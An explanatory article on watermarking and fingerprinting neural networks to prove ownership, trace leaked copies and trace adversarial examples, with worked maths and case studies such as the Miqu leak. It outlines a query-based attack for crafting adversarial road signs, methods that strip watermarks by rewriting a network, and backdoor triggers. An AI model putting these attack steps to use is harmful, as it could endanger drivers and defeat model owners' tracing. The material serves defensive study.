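# Neural Network Watermarking for Ownership and Leak Tracing, and the Tracing of Adversarial Examples

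## One seller, many copies, and three kinds of evidence

Neural network watermarking puts a hidden mark into a trained model so that its maker can recognise the model later. The mark may sit in the model's internal numbers, or it may appear only in the model's answers to certain secret inputs. The motive is largely commercial, because a large model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. A company that releases a model under a licence forbidding commercial use also cannot see whether somebody else's website is running it.

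An ownership watermark shows who made a model and is the same in every copy. A seller can also give each customer a slightly different mark, called a recipient mark, to trace a leaked copy to one customer. In a smaller line of research, researchers start from a single manipulated input and try to work out which customer's copy the attacker used to make it. In a 2023 paper, Fang and colleagues call this a stronger form of watermarking.

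### Ten buyers and three finds

Suppose a company trains a network to recognise traffic signs in camera images and distributes it to ten carmakers. The company is the seller, each carmaker is a buyer, and the instance a buyer receives is that buyer's copy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) call this the seller-buyer distribution setting in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*. In their version, a copy may be installed in a vehicle or run as a remote service that the buyer subscribes to. Suppose also that the seller keeps all ten copies and a record of which buyer received each one.

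Some months later, someone posts a file of weights on a forum. A rival firm opens an online sign-recognition service that behaves much like the seller's model, including in its mistakes. Someone also puts a few stickers on a stop sign that make customers' cars classify it as a speed limit sign.

Each find gives an investigator something different to work with. With the weights file, she can read every number in the network and run it on as many images as she likes. With the rival's service, she can send images and look at the answers for as long as the rival allows it. The road sign is a single input and contains no model, so the most she can do is photograph it and run the photograph through the ten copies on file. The photograph is also an imperfect record of the pattern the attacker computed, because light, angle and camera blur alter it.

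### Weights, and what people do to them

Weights are the numbers inside a network that determine its output. A large language model has billions of them, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains, and a sign classifier has far fewer. Training sets their values. The seller shows the network a labelled photograph, measures how far its output lies from the correct label with a loss function $J$, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

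$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the photograph, $y$ for its label and $\eta$ for the size of the nudge. The seller repeats this step over many thousands of photographs.

For each photograph, the finished classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Logits of 5 for "stop", 3 for "give way" and 0 for "speed limit" become roughly 88%, 12% and under 1%. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

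A model rarely stays as its maker left it, and the usual edits matter here because any of them may damage a mark:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, for instance on another country's signs, and shifts the existing weights somewhat.
- Pruning sets the weights that contribute least to zero, which makes the model smaller or faster.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits per weight only 16 different values remain, where 16 bits allow 65,536.
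- Distillation trains a new model, often called the student or surrogate, to imitate the answers of an existing one.

People routinely fine-tune and quantize language models when deploying them, and *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* reports that these steps often remove marks that rely on a few memorised answers. So an investigator should expect the file on the forum to differ from all ten copies on record, even if it began as one of them.

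Distillation is a harder case because the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. The imitator can train on the teacher's logits, which carry much information about each image, or on its final answers alone. The forum post *How To Catch a Distilled Model* covers both methods and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid using their models' outputs to train competitors. But US agencies accuse six China-based firms of using large distillation campaigns to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

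The rival's sign-recognition service could therefore be a buyer's copy, an edited copy, a student of one, or an independently built product that happens to resemble the seller's. Agreement on ordinary signs is weak evidence of copying, because any two classifiers that each get 98% of those signs right must agree on at least 96% of them. Shared mistakes are better evidence, though two firms that trained on the same public photographs may share some mistakes too.

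### Access, and how an attacker finds an adversarial example

An investigator or attacker with white-box access can read a model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. The outputs may include the logits or the probabilities; if the model returns just the final class, the access is called "hard-label". The seller has white-box access to its own ten copies and to the file on the forum, and perhaps no more than hard-label access to the rival's service.

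Zhang and colleagues assume that a buyer cannot read the weights of its copy, either because the copy runs on a remote server or because the seller has sealed it into protected hardware in the car. If so, a weights file should appear on a forum only if somebody has broken the protection or the seller handed out unprotected files.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, while a person still sees what was there before. With white-box access, making one is training turned around. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the simplest attacks, does this in a single step:

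$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon$ is 8, a person will hardly notice the difference. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind from a random starting point and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original image.

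A hard-label attacker has no gradient to follow, and sees only "stop" or "speed limit". That is enough, because the answer changes somewhere. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images where the model's answer flips from one class to another, and the attacker can locate it by asking questions on both sides:

1. Take a photograph of a stop sign and any image that the copy already labels "speed limit".
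2. Blend the two half and half and send in the result. If the copy answers "speed limit", blend in more of the stop sign, and if it answers "stop", blend in less. Halving the interval each time, ten queries pin down the crossing point to about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.
3. The blend at the crossing point still looks like a mixture. Try small random moves along the boundary, keep those for which the answer stays "speed limit", and after each one move closer to the original photograph.
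4. Stop when the image looks like an ordinary stop sign and the copy still calls it a speed limit.

This is in outline the boundary attack, one of three hard-label attacks that Zhang and colleagues test. The other two, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, use their queries more cleverly in the third step. At a point $x_t$ on the boundary, HopSkipJump sends in $B$ copies of the image, each with a little noise added in a random direction $u_b$, and computes

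$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the noise and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the copy gives the wrong answer the attacker wants and $-1$ if it does not. Directions that lead into the wrong-answer region add up and the others count against them, so the average points roughly straight across the boundary. The attacker has estimated a gradient from yes-or-no answers.

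All of this takes many queries, and Zhang and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a plausible number for a car. Each query means putting a crafted image in front of the car's sensors and recording the car's response, perhaps with some of the parts taken out. Nobody could do that to a stranger's car unnoticed, so a malicious buyer would use their own car to find a pattern that works, then put it on a real road sign and wait for another buyer's car to drive past. Zhang and colleagues call this a replication attack.

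The attack works only if the adversarial example transfers, meaning that it also fools copies other than the one it was made on. If all ten buyers hold identical copies, transfer is certain. Models that different people trained on similar data often share weaknesses too, so an attacker who cannot open a model can sometimes build a surrogate, attack the surrogate with white-box methods and use the resulting example against the original. But when Zhang and colleagues trained copies independently, so that they differed only through the randomness of training, HopSkipJump examples made on one copy fooled another only 6.5% of the time on a standard dataset of German traffic signs.

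Transfer makes an adversarial sign harder to trace. If the copies are identical, the sign fools them all equally, and the investigator has no evidence of which one it came from. If they differ, she has something to compare. But the sign was discovered because it fooled a car other than the attacker's, so it works on at least two copies, and a list of the copies it fools will not by itself identify the source. She also needs some other trace of the copy the attacker used to find the sign.

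### Three questions, and a word with two meanings

The finds raise three questions that are easy to confuse: who owns this model, whose copy leaked, and whose copy was used to make this attack?

| Find | What the investigator can examine | Questions it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file on a forum | Every weight, and answers to unlimited queries | Whose model is this? Whose copy leaked? |
| Rival's online service | Answers to queries, perhaps the final class only | Whose model is this? Whose copy leaked? |
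| Doctored road sign | One input, run through the seller's own ten copies | On whose copy was this attack made? |

An ownership watermark can identify whose model it is but not whose copy leaked, since all ten buyers hold the same mark. In principle, four yes-or-no marks are enough to tell ten buyers apart, because they give 16 combinations, if nobody tampers with them. With the road sign, a guess among ten buyers is right one time in ten. Any tracing method has to do much better than that before a seller could act on it, because an innocent customer may lose its contract after a false accusation (naming a buyer who was not the source).

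Even a correct answer identifies only a copy, not the person responsible. If the sign points to Buyer 7's copy, the culprit may be Buyer 7, an employee, or a thief who took the copy from either of them. Once a copy is posted on a forum, anyone can use it to make attacks.

The literature uses "fingerprint" in two senses. Some authors use it for a mark that somebody adds to a model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) embed fingerprints in a model so that its owner can recognise it from its answers, and many papers on recipient marks use the same word for marks that differ from buyer to buyer. Other authors use it for a property the model already has, such as the exact shape of its decision boundary, that can identify the model or its descendants. "Intrinsic fingerprint" is the clearer name for such a property, and "ownership watermark"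 and "recipient mark" distinguish the two kinds of added mark.

### The Miqu leak and later cases

The best-known leak of a marked model happened in January 2024. On or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of the language model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. An anonymous user posted a link on the message board 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. People soon asked whose it was. Its prompt format matched the one used by the French company Mistral, and one machine-learning scientist wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

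Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak in a post that TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. He suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the files to be removed.

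The public record does not show that watermarking traced the Mistral leak. Mensch mentioned the watermark in a parenthesis and did not explain how Mistral knew where the leak came from. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* repeat his statement without explaining it. In the Hugging Face thread, *Might consider attribution*, one commenter asks whether quantizing the model had got round the watermark, and another replies that Mistral itself had shared a quantized version, but both are outsiders who are guessing. Mistral had only "a few selected customers" for the model, so access logs, a process of elimination or a confession could also have identified the source. It is also unclear whether the mark differed from customer to customer. If it did not, it could have shown that the model was Mistral's but not which customer's copy had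 leaked.

The nearest parallel from 2026 is the theft of data from Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two breaches in October. Accounts of what the hackers took differ. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia, citing the company, includes model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that the earlier breach reached partly built models in some cases. None of these reports describes stolen weights appearing in public or anyone using a mark to trace them. But the breach shows how a buyer's copy could leak through a supplier's machines, in which case a recipient mark would lead the seller to a buyer who had leaked nothing.

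Some events that the press calls leaks involve no weights. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a group had gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. Such a group can send queries and collect answers, which is enough for distillation or a black-box attack, but it has no weights file to post. David Lindner, a security executive whom Fortune interviewed, thought thousands of people across those companies probably had access, so a mark that identified one company would still have left many suspects.

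## Marks written into the weights

For a leak like the weights file on the forum, the most direct mark is one written into the weights themselves. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) published what they believed was the first method for this. The owner trains the network on its ordinary task while also pushing a few hundred secret sums of its weights to be positive or negative, and the pattern of signs is the mark.

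### How the mark goes in and comes out

The method uses a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image classifiers. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, and each filter produces one output channel. The layer Uchida and colleagues used most has 64 filters, each 3 by 3 and 64 channels deep, so each filter contains 576 weights.

1. The owner averages the 64 filters position by position, which gives a vector $w$ of 576 numbers. The order of filters in a layer is arbitrary, since anyone can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match, and the average is the same in any order.
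2. The owner chooses $T$ bits $b_1,\dots,b_T$ and draws a secret matrix $X$ with $T$ rows and 576 columns, in which every entry is an independent random number from the standard normal distribution.
3. The owner trains the network with the loss $E = E_0 + \lambda E_R$, where $E_0$ is the ordinary loss for recognising images and $E_R$ is a penalty for wrong bits:

$$E_R = -\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\big), \qquad y_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i X_{ji}w_i\Big)$$

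4. To read the mark later, the owner computes $Xw$ from the suspect file and writes 1 for every sum that is zero or more and 0 for every negative one.

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so $y_j$ acts like a probability that bit $j$ is 1. Uchida and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which keeps the penalty's effect on the weights small. Training changes $w$ while $X$ stays fixed, and the gradient of the penalty, $X^{\top}(y-b)$, moves $w$ along the rows of $X$ whose bits are wrong or only barely right.

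A toy layer shows the arithmetic. Suppose it has two filters with four weights each, (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4, −0.3, −0.1), so that $w$ = (0.4, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2). The owner wants the bits 1, 0, 1 and has this matrix, with whole numbers to keep the sums easy:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&2&0\\0&2&1&1\\1&1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The three sums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. All are positive, so the extracted bits are 1, 1, 1 and the second is wrong. The sigmoid values are about 0.52, 0.57 and 0.57, which makes the gradient roughly (−0.90, 1.20, −0.38, 1.00). One step of size 0.2 against the gradient moves $w$ to about (0.58, −0.14, −0.02, 0.00). The sums become roughly 0.7, −0.3 and 0.4, so the bits are now 1, 0, 1. In real training, the image loss also changes these weights at every step, and the network ends up with values that work for both purposes.

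A large network can hold a mark in its weights because many different settings of those weights do the ordinary task about equally well. Adding the mark after training, however, can make the network less accurate. When Uchida and colleagues edited a trained network's weights directly to insert the bits, without regard to the image task, they got every bit right only in versions whose test error had risen from 8.04% to 10.57% or more.

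### The chance of a false match

Suppose the seller has embedded 64 bits and reads the same layer of the file from the forum. If the file is somebody else's model, each secret sum is as likely to be positive as negative, because the seller drew the rows of $X$ at random and without reference to that model. The 64 signs then behave like 64 independent coin tosses, and the chance that all of them match is

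$$2^{-64} \approx 5.4\times 10^{-20}.$$

An edited copy may have a few damaged bits, so the seller would probably accept a near match. If it accepts 56 or more out of 64, the chance that an unrelated model passes is

$$2^{-64}\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{64}{k} = \frac{5{,}130{,}659{,}561}{2^{64}} \approx 2.8\times 10^{-10},$$

or about one in 3.6 billion. A seller who checked a million unrelated models this way would have roughly one chance in 3,600 of a single false match. An unrelated model typically matches 32 bits, give or take four, so 56 is six standard deviations above what chance gives.

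These figures assume that the seller fixed both the matrix and the bits before seeing the suspect model. Someone who already has a model's weights can forge a mark by choosing a matrix that extracts whatever bits they want from those weights.

Uchida and colleagues suggest that an owner could trace a leak to one buyer by fine-tuning a different mark into each recipient's copy. A later scheme, DeepMarks, develops this idea.

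### What the 2017 tests found

The test network was a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes. With a 256-bit mark it misclassified 7.97% of the test images, compared with 8.04% for the same network without one, so the mark did not visibly reduce accuracy. The random matrix did better than two simpler designs, which tied each bit to a single averaged weight (8.21% error) or to the difference between two (8.37%). Both simpler designs also distorted the distribution of the layer's weights so much that an outsider might notice the mark.

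Larger marks were harder to fit. Uchida and colleagues tried up to 2,048 bits in layers with 576, 1,152 and 2,304 averaged weights, and found that the penalty or the test error rose once the bits outnumbered the averaged weights. With 2,048 bits in the layer with 1,152, the test error was 8.93%. They concluded that the number of bits should stay below the number of averaged weights. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) notes that a payload above this limit is possible. The two accounts are compatible because each bit fixes only the sign of a sum, not its size, so some surplus bits can fit with a higher penalty or test error.

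The mark survived fine-tuning. All 256 bits were still correct after further training on CIFAR-10, including in a network that Uchida and colleagues had marked while training it on a different picture set. If fine-tuning changes $w$ by a vector $\delta$, bit $j$ flips only if $\delta$ moves the $j$-th secret sum past zero. Someone who does not know $X$ moves $w$ in a direction unrelated to the rows of $X$, so the shift in each sum has a standard deviation equal to the length of $\delta$. Bits whose sums are much further from zero than that are safe.

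Pruning did even less damage relative to how much it changed the layer. Uchida and colleagues set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero and still recovered every bit of the mark. At 80%, two of the 256 bits were wrong. Small weights contribute little to the secret sums, so removing them barely changes those sums. Published pruning methods of the time removed between 16% and 78% of such weights in two well-known networks. The team did not test quantization, which they judged milder than pruning.

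These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the network was small and nobody in the fine-tuning and pruning tests was trying to destroy the mark. In a preliminary trial, however, Uchida and colleagues embedded a second mark on top of the first, which corrupted 30.9% of the first mark's bits in the smallest layer but only 0.4% in the largest.

### DeepSigns and the use of activations

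*DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) moved the mark from the weights to the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons output. Activations depend on the image being processed as well as on the weights, which are the same for every image.

The owner of the sign classifier would choose a hidden layer and one or more classes, say "stop" and "give way". For each chosen class, the vector $\mu$ is the average of the layer's activations over images of that class. Training then adds two terms to the loss. One pulls the activations for each image towards the average of its own class and away from the averages of the others, so that each class forms a tight cluster. The other is the same cross-entropy penalty as before, with $\mu$ in place of $w$ and a secret random matrix $A$ in place of $X$. A bit is 1 if its entry in $\sigma(\mu A)$ exceeds 0.5, which happens when its secret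 sum is positive.

*DICTION* (2022) describes several of these schemes in a common form, in which a vector is extracted from the network and then projected onto bits. DeepSigns changes only the first step.

The change has practical consequences. With Uchida's scheme the owner needs only the file, the matrix and the expected bits. With DeepSigns the owner must also keep a set of secret key images, run them through the suspect network and record what happens at the chosen layer. In return, Rouhani and colleagues argue, the mark has more room, leaves no visible trace in the distribution of the weights and stands up better to somebody writing a second mark over it. The owner still needs white-box access, because an ordinary online service does not return the activations of its hidden layers. (DeepSigns also has a second version that uses only the network's final answers.)

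### Same function, different weights

Both schemes rely on the position of each number in the vector. The reading step multiplies the seventeenth number in the suspect model's vector by the seventeenth column of the secret matrix, assuming it is the same number the owner marked. But the numbering of neurons inside a network is arbitrary, and many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function.

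Reversing the order of the toy layer's averages destroys its mark, even though the values stay the same. After marking, the averages were about (0.58, −0.14, −0.02, 0.00), which gave the bits 1, 0, 1. In reverse order, they give sums of about −0.3, 0.4 and −0.6, which read 0, 1, 0, so every bit is wrong. With a long mark, about half the bits would be right by chance.

Averaging over the filters protects Uchida's scheme against reordering the marked layer's filters, but not against changing the channels that arrive from the previous layer. Other researchers had shown how to convert a trained network into one with a different shape but the same function, and Uchida and colleagues warned in their 2017 paper that such a conversion might make their mark undetectable.

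In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested nine published schemes, including Uchida's and DeepSigns, and all nine failed. The attack, which they call neural structural obfuscation, rewrites a network so that it gives the same output for every input but its internal layout no longer fits the step that reads the mark. The DeepSigns network kept its accuracy of 89.94%, while the share of wrong bits in its mark rose from zero to 47.59%, about what random guessing would give. In several schemes, the layer no longer had the size that the reading step expected, so the step could not run until the researchers adapted it.

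Moving the mark to activations gave little protection against this rewriting, because the list of activations follows the layout of the layer that produces them. Yan and colleagues call DeepSigns "almost as vulnerable" as Uchida's scheme. The result is more serious than the older pruning tests, because pruning a network hard enough to erase a mark also ruins the network, while the rewriting does not reduce accuracy and needs no training data, further training or knowledge of which scheme the owner used.

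Yan and colleagues also examined whether an owner could undo the damage. An owner who knew exactly how the rewriting worked, but no longer had the original network, could find and remove the redundant neurons but could not tell how the remaining ones had been rescaled. As a result, 52.99% of the bits in Uchida's scheme were still wrong after the removal, and the error rates for the other eight schemes also stayed above 50%. Yan and colleagues argue that an owner who still had the original network could compare the two, restore the order and scale of the neurons, and read the mark again.

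### Restoring the network before reading it

A preprint by Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, takes up the repair. Their tool, CANON, converts a suspect network to a standard form before anyone tries to read a mark. It works in three stages:

1. CANON runs a set of probe inputs through the network and records how strongly each channel responds to each one. The probes can be synthetic, so the owner does not need the training data.
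2. It looks for groups of channels that switch on and off together and whose responses stay in fixed proportion. If the combined effect of a group on every later layer is close to zero, CANON removes the group. Otherwise it merges the group into one channel.
3. It adjusts every later layer that uses the changed channels, so that the network's function stays the same. This takes care in modern image networks, where one layer may feed several others and branches split and rejoin.

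Jiang and colleagues tested the same nine schemes on four image networks with five versions of the rewriting. They mostly used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and repeated the tests for one network on the harder CIFAR-100 pictures. They report recovery in 100% of cases with no change in accuracy, typically in around ten seconds and mostly in under a minute. CANON did not change the structure of untampered marked networks.

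The 100% figure depends on having a clean copy of the original. For each recovered network, Jiang and colleagues matched the channels of the marked layers one to one with those of the clean copy, allowing for changes of order and scale, and counted a success if the weights agreed. The weights did agree, with an error of 0.0000 in the runs where the paper lists it. Jiang and colleagues then gave the recovered network the clean copy's score for the mark.

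Running Uchida's reading step directly on the recovered weights worked much less well, getting 43% to 60% of the bits right in the main tests, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most of the other schemes did no better. The exception was a scheme called RIGA, for which direct reading got 90% to 99% right. In a milder test on one network, without deliberate reordering and rescaling, direct reading got every bit of Uchida's mark right for three of the five versions of the rewriting, but only 58% and 69% for the other two.

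The reply shows that an owner with the original can reverse the damage, much as Yan and colleagues had predicted. Its advance is a repair method that runs automatically, works on networks with branches, and doesn't require knowing which version of the rewriting the attacker used. The method would suit the seller of the sign classifier, who keeps all ten copies on file.

But a seller in that position needs the mark less. If thousands of weights in the suspect file match the seller's own copy once both are in the same order and scale, the match is already strong evidence of copying. It doesn't show which of two parties with the same network trained it, or which of ten nearly identical copies leaked, and a mark could still help answer those questions.

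Jiang and colleagues guarantee CANON only against rewritings that leave the network's function intact, so the guarantee does not cover a thief who then fine-tunes the network. CANON also does not carry its corrections across attention or layer normalization, which standard language models use throughout. The recovery figures therefore apply to convolutional image networks.

Some newer schemes need the original from the start. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) adds a small multiple of a number sequence to the weights of one layer, then fine-tunes the network to restore its accuracy. The sequence comes from the rule $x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n)$ with $r$ = 3.9 and a starting value of 0.5, so it begins 0.5, 0.975, 0.095, 0.335 and never settles into a repeating pattern. Changing either number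 slightly soon produces a completely different sequence, and the two numbers serve as the owner's key.

To check a suspect model, the owner extracts the mark from differences in the weights and runs a search for the key that best reproduces it. Sangeeth and colleagues report that the mark stays detectable after fine-tuning on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because the search always returns some best fit, the strength of the evidence depends on how close that fit is, and the simple coin-toss calculation for 64 bits does not apply.

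### Getting hold of the weights

All of these schemes require the suspect model's weights, which the seller doesn't have for the rival's online service. Yan and colleagues, following an earlier proposal, describe a dispute in which the owner first gathers evidence of copying by querying the service, then obtains the weights through law enforcement. The owner would therefore need a case based on the service's answers alone before anyone could look for a mark in the weights. Even then, the search would probably find nothing if the rival's model is a distilled student.

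## Marks read from a model's answers

Against the rival's online service, a mark is useful to the seller only if it shows in the answers. Most marks of this kind rely on a trigger set: secret inputs to which the seller has trained the model to give chosen answers. An honest sign classifier has no reason to label a particular abstract picture "give way". If the rival's service does so, and also gives the chosen answers to most of another 99 abstract pictures, it probably descends from the seller's model. (Owners of language models can use secret phrases in the same way.)

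### Embedding and checking a trigger set

The technique began as an attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody trains into a model, such as answering "speed limit" whenever a stop sign carries a certain sticker. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used backdoors as ownership watermarks. Their method works as follows:

1. The owner collects 100 abstract images and draws a class at random for each one.
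2. The owner publishes a commitment to every image and label, which works like a sealed envelope. One way to make it is to run the image and a random string through a cryptographic hash function and post the short output on a time-stamped public record. Nobody can recover the image from the output, and the owner cannot later find a different image that fits it.
3. The owner trains the network on its ordinary task and adds two of the secret images to every batch of training photographs.
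4. In a dispute, the owner opens the envelopes in front of a judge. The judge checks them against the public record, confirms that the labels are not simply the correct ones, and sends the images to the suspect model. The claim succeeds if all but a small fraction of the answers match.

The commitments prevent a simple forgery. Without them, anyone could run somebody else's model on 100 unusual pictures, write down the answers and present the list as a trigger set, much as a forger can choose a secret matrix to fit weights that already exist. A forger who must publish the list before seeing the model can't do this. The judge's check on the labels also stops a forger from submitting 100 ordinary photographs that any good model would get right.

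Once the owner reveals the triggers to prove ownership, an infringer can retrain the model to remove their effect. Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several trigger sets and revealing one per dispute, though embedding too many reduces the model's accuracy. They also sketch a cryptographic proof that would convince outsiders without revealing the remaining triggers, but they leave an efficient version for later work.

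The mark did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 93.81% with the mark and 93.42% without it. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it scored 66.51% with the mark and 66.64% without it. Every marked network, including those marked only after ordinary training, gave the chosen answer to every trigger. Marks present from the start of training survived fine-tuning at least as well as marks added later.

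Adi and colleagues also retrained the CIFAR-10 network on a different set of photographs, then put its original output layer back before testing. With that layer restored, the network still gave 72% of the chosen answers. The seller could restore that layer in the weights file from the forum but not in the rival's service.

### Stamps, unrelated images and noise

Abstract pictures are not the only possible triggers. A team at IBM, Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, developed three kinds, which VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* describes as meaningful content, irrelevant data and noise. For the sign classifier they might look like this:

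- Meaningful content: the word "TEST" stamped on photographs of stop signs, with the label "speed limit".
- Irrelevant data: pictures of handwritten digits, again with the label "speed limit".
- Noise: photographs of stop signs under one fixed pattern of speckle, with the same label.

The seller can put a stamp or a noise pattern on any photograph, so it never runs out of fresh queries. But the whole mark then depends on one pattern. Anyone who discovered the stamp could stick it on a real stop sign and fool the cars of all ten carmakers, so a stamp is a poor choice for this kind of product. Unrelated images carry less of that risk because they do not appear on roads. However, the rival can refuse to answer inputs that don't look like road signs.

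The three kinds reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, rebuilt all three on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracies of 92.86% for the stamp and 92.42% for each of the other two, compared with 93.16% for an unmarked network. All three marked networks gave the intended output for every trigger.

A patent claim published on USPTO.report lists the same three kinds of trigger. Under its wording, a remote service counts as running the owner's model if its reply to a trigger contains one of the chosen labels. One matching reply is weak evidence, because a model that guesses among ten classes will match one trigger in ten.

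### How many matches are enough

Suppose the seller has 100 triggers with random labels, its classifier has ten classes, and the rival's service gives 30 of the chosen answers. An unrelated model would match each trigger with probability 1/10, which makes ten matches on average, with a standard deviation of three. The chance that it reaches 30 or more is

$$P(X\ge 30)=\sum_{k=30}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{100-k}\approx 2.4\times10^{-8},$$

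or about one in 41 million. The seller can therefore make a strong case even if editing has destroyed most of the mark.

This calculation holds even if the unrelated model does not answer at random, because the seller drew the labels at random. If the model calls every abstract picture "stop", for example, it matches about ten of the 100, since about ten have that label. In the test on weights, the randomness came from the secret matrix in the same way. As expected, Adi and colleagues' unmarked networks matched 7% of the triggers on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and none on ImageNet.

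If the labels are not random, the figure of 1/10 may be badly wrong. Suppose all 100 triggers are noise images with the label "speed limit". An unrelated model that classifies noise as "speed limit" would match every one. With the "TEST" stamp, the match rate is likely to be below 1/10, since a model that ignores the stamp answers "stop" each time and matches none. In such cases the seller has to train or collect independent models for the same task, run the triggers through them to measure the baseline, and set the threshold well above the highest score. These models should include good ones trained on similar data, because the rival will probably claim to have built such a model.

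### Moving the boundary around adversarial examples

The owner can also use adversarial examples as test inputs. These examples lie close to the decision boundary, where models differ most, so a small adjustment there can distinguish one model from others without changing its answers to ordinary images. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) used this idea to mark models in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*.

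The owner uses the Fast Gradient Sign Method to alter images the model classifies correctly. Half of the secret inputs are altered images that fool the model, and half are ones it still gets right. The owner then fine-tunes the model until it classifies all of them correctly. This shifts the model's decision boundary slightly to take in the images that fooled it, while the other half keep the boundary from moving elsewhere. Le Merrer and colleagues compare this to stitching around the points.

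To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the inputs and counts the wrong answers. A marked copy should make few mistakes, whereas many of these inputs should fool an unrelated model because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Sending 100 inputs would have cost about one cent at the prices Le Merrer and colleagues quote for an Amazon service in January 2018.

They assume that an unrelated model gets each input right half the time, reasoning that only two classes are likely so close to the boundary. They count a suspect as marked if it makes fewer than 42 errors in 100. Even if the assumption holds, the seller would wrongly accuse about 4.4% of unrelated models. A stricter threshold would lower that figure, but the assumption itself is doubtful. In tests with three small networks that read handwritten digits, some unmarked networks were counted as marked when the alterations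 to the images were weak, though none were at the strongest setting.

The expected answers are also the correct ones, so a competitor that trained its own model to resist adversarial examples would answer many of these inputs correctly, and the test would count that as evidence of theft.

The average drop in accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points in any network. When Le Merrer and colleagues fine-tuned the marked networks on 1,000 new adversarial examples, the average number of errors on the secret inputs rose to between 18 and 37, depending on the network, and the mark usually remained readable. All of these tests assume that the suspect model began as an exact copy of the marked one. Le Merrer and colleagues name surrogates as a problem for later work.

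### Adversarial examples that fool only surrogates

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, leave the model as it is and search for inputs that already set it apart. This makes their method an intrinsic fingerprint. They look for adversarial examples that fool the model and its surrogates into the same wrong answer but do not have that effect on independently trained models, and they call such examples conferrable. For an input $x$ and a wrong class $t$, the score is

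$$\mathrm{Confer}(x,t)=\Pr_{S}[S(x)=t]\cdot\big(1-\Pr_{R}[R(x)=t]\big),$$

where $S$ ranges over surrogates and $R$ over independent models.

The owner trains 18 surrogates on the model's answers and 18 independent models on the true labels. The owner then alters ordinary images by gradient steps, as in other white-box attacks, but with a loss that rewards agreement among the surrogates and disagreement with the independent models. Only examples that score at least 0.95 are kept. If all 18 surrogates classify an altered stop sign as "speed limit" but one independent model also misclassifies it, the example scores 17/18, or 0.944, and is discarded.

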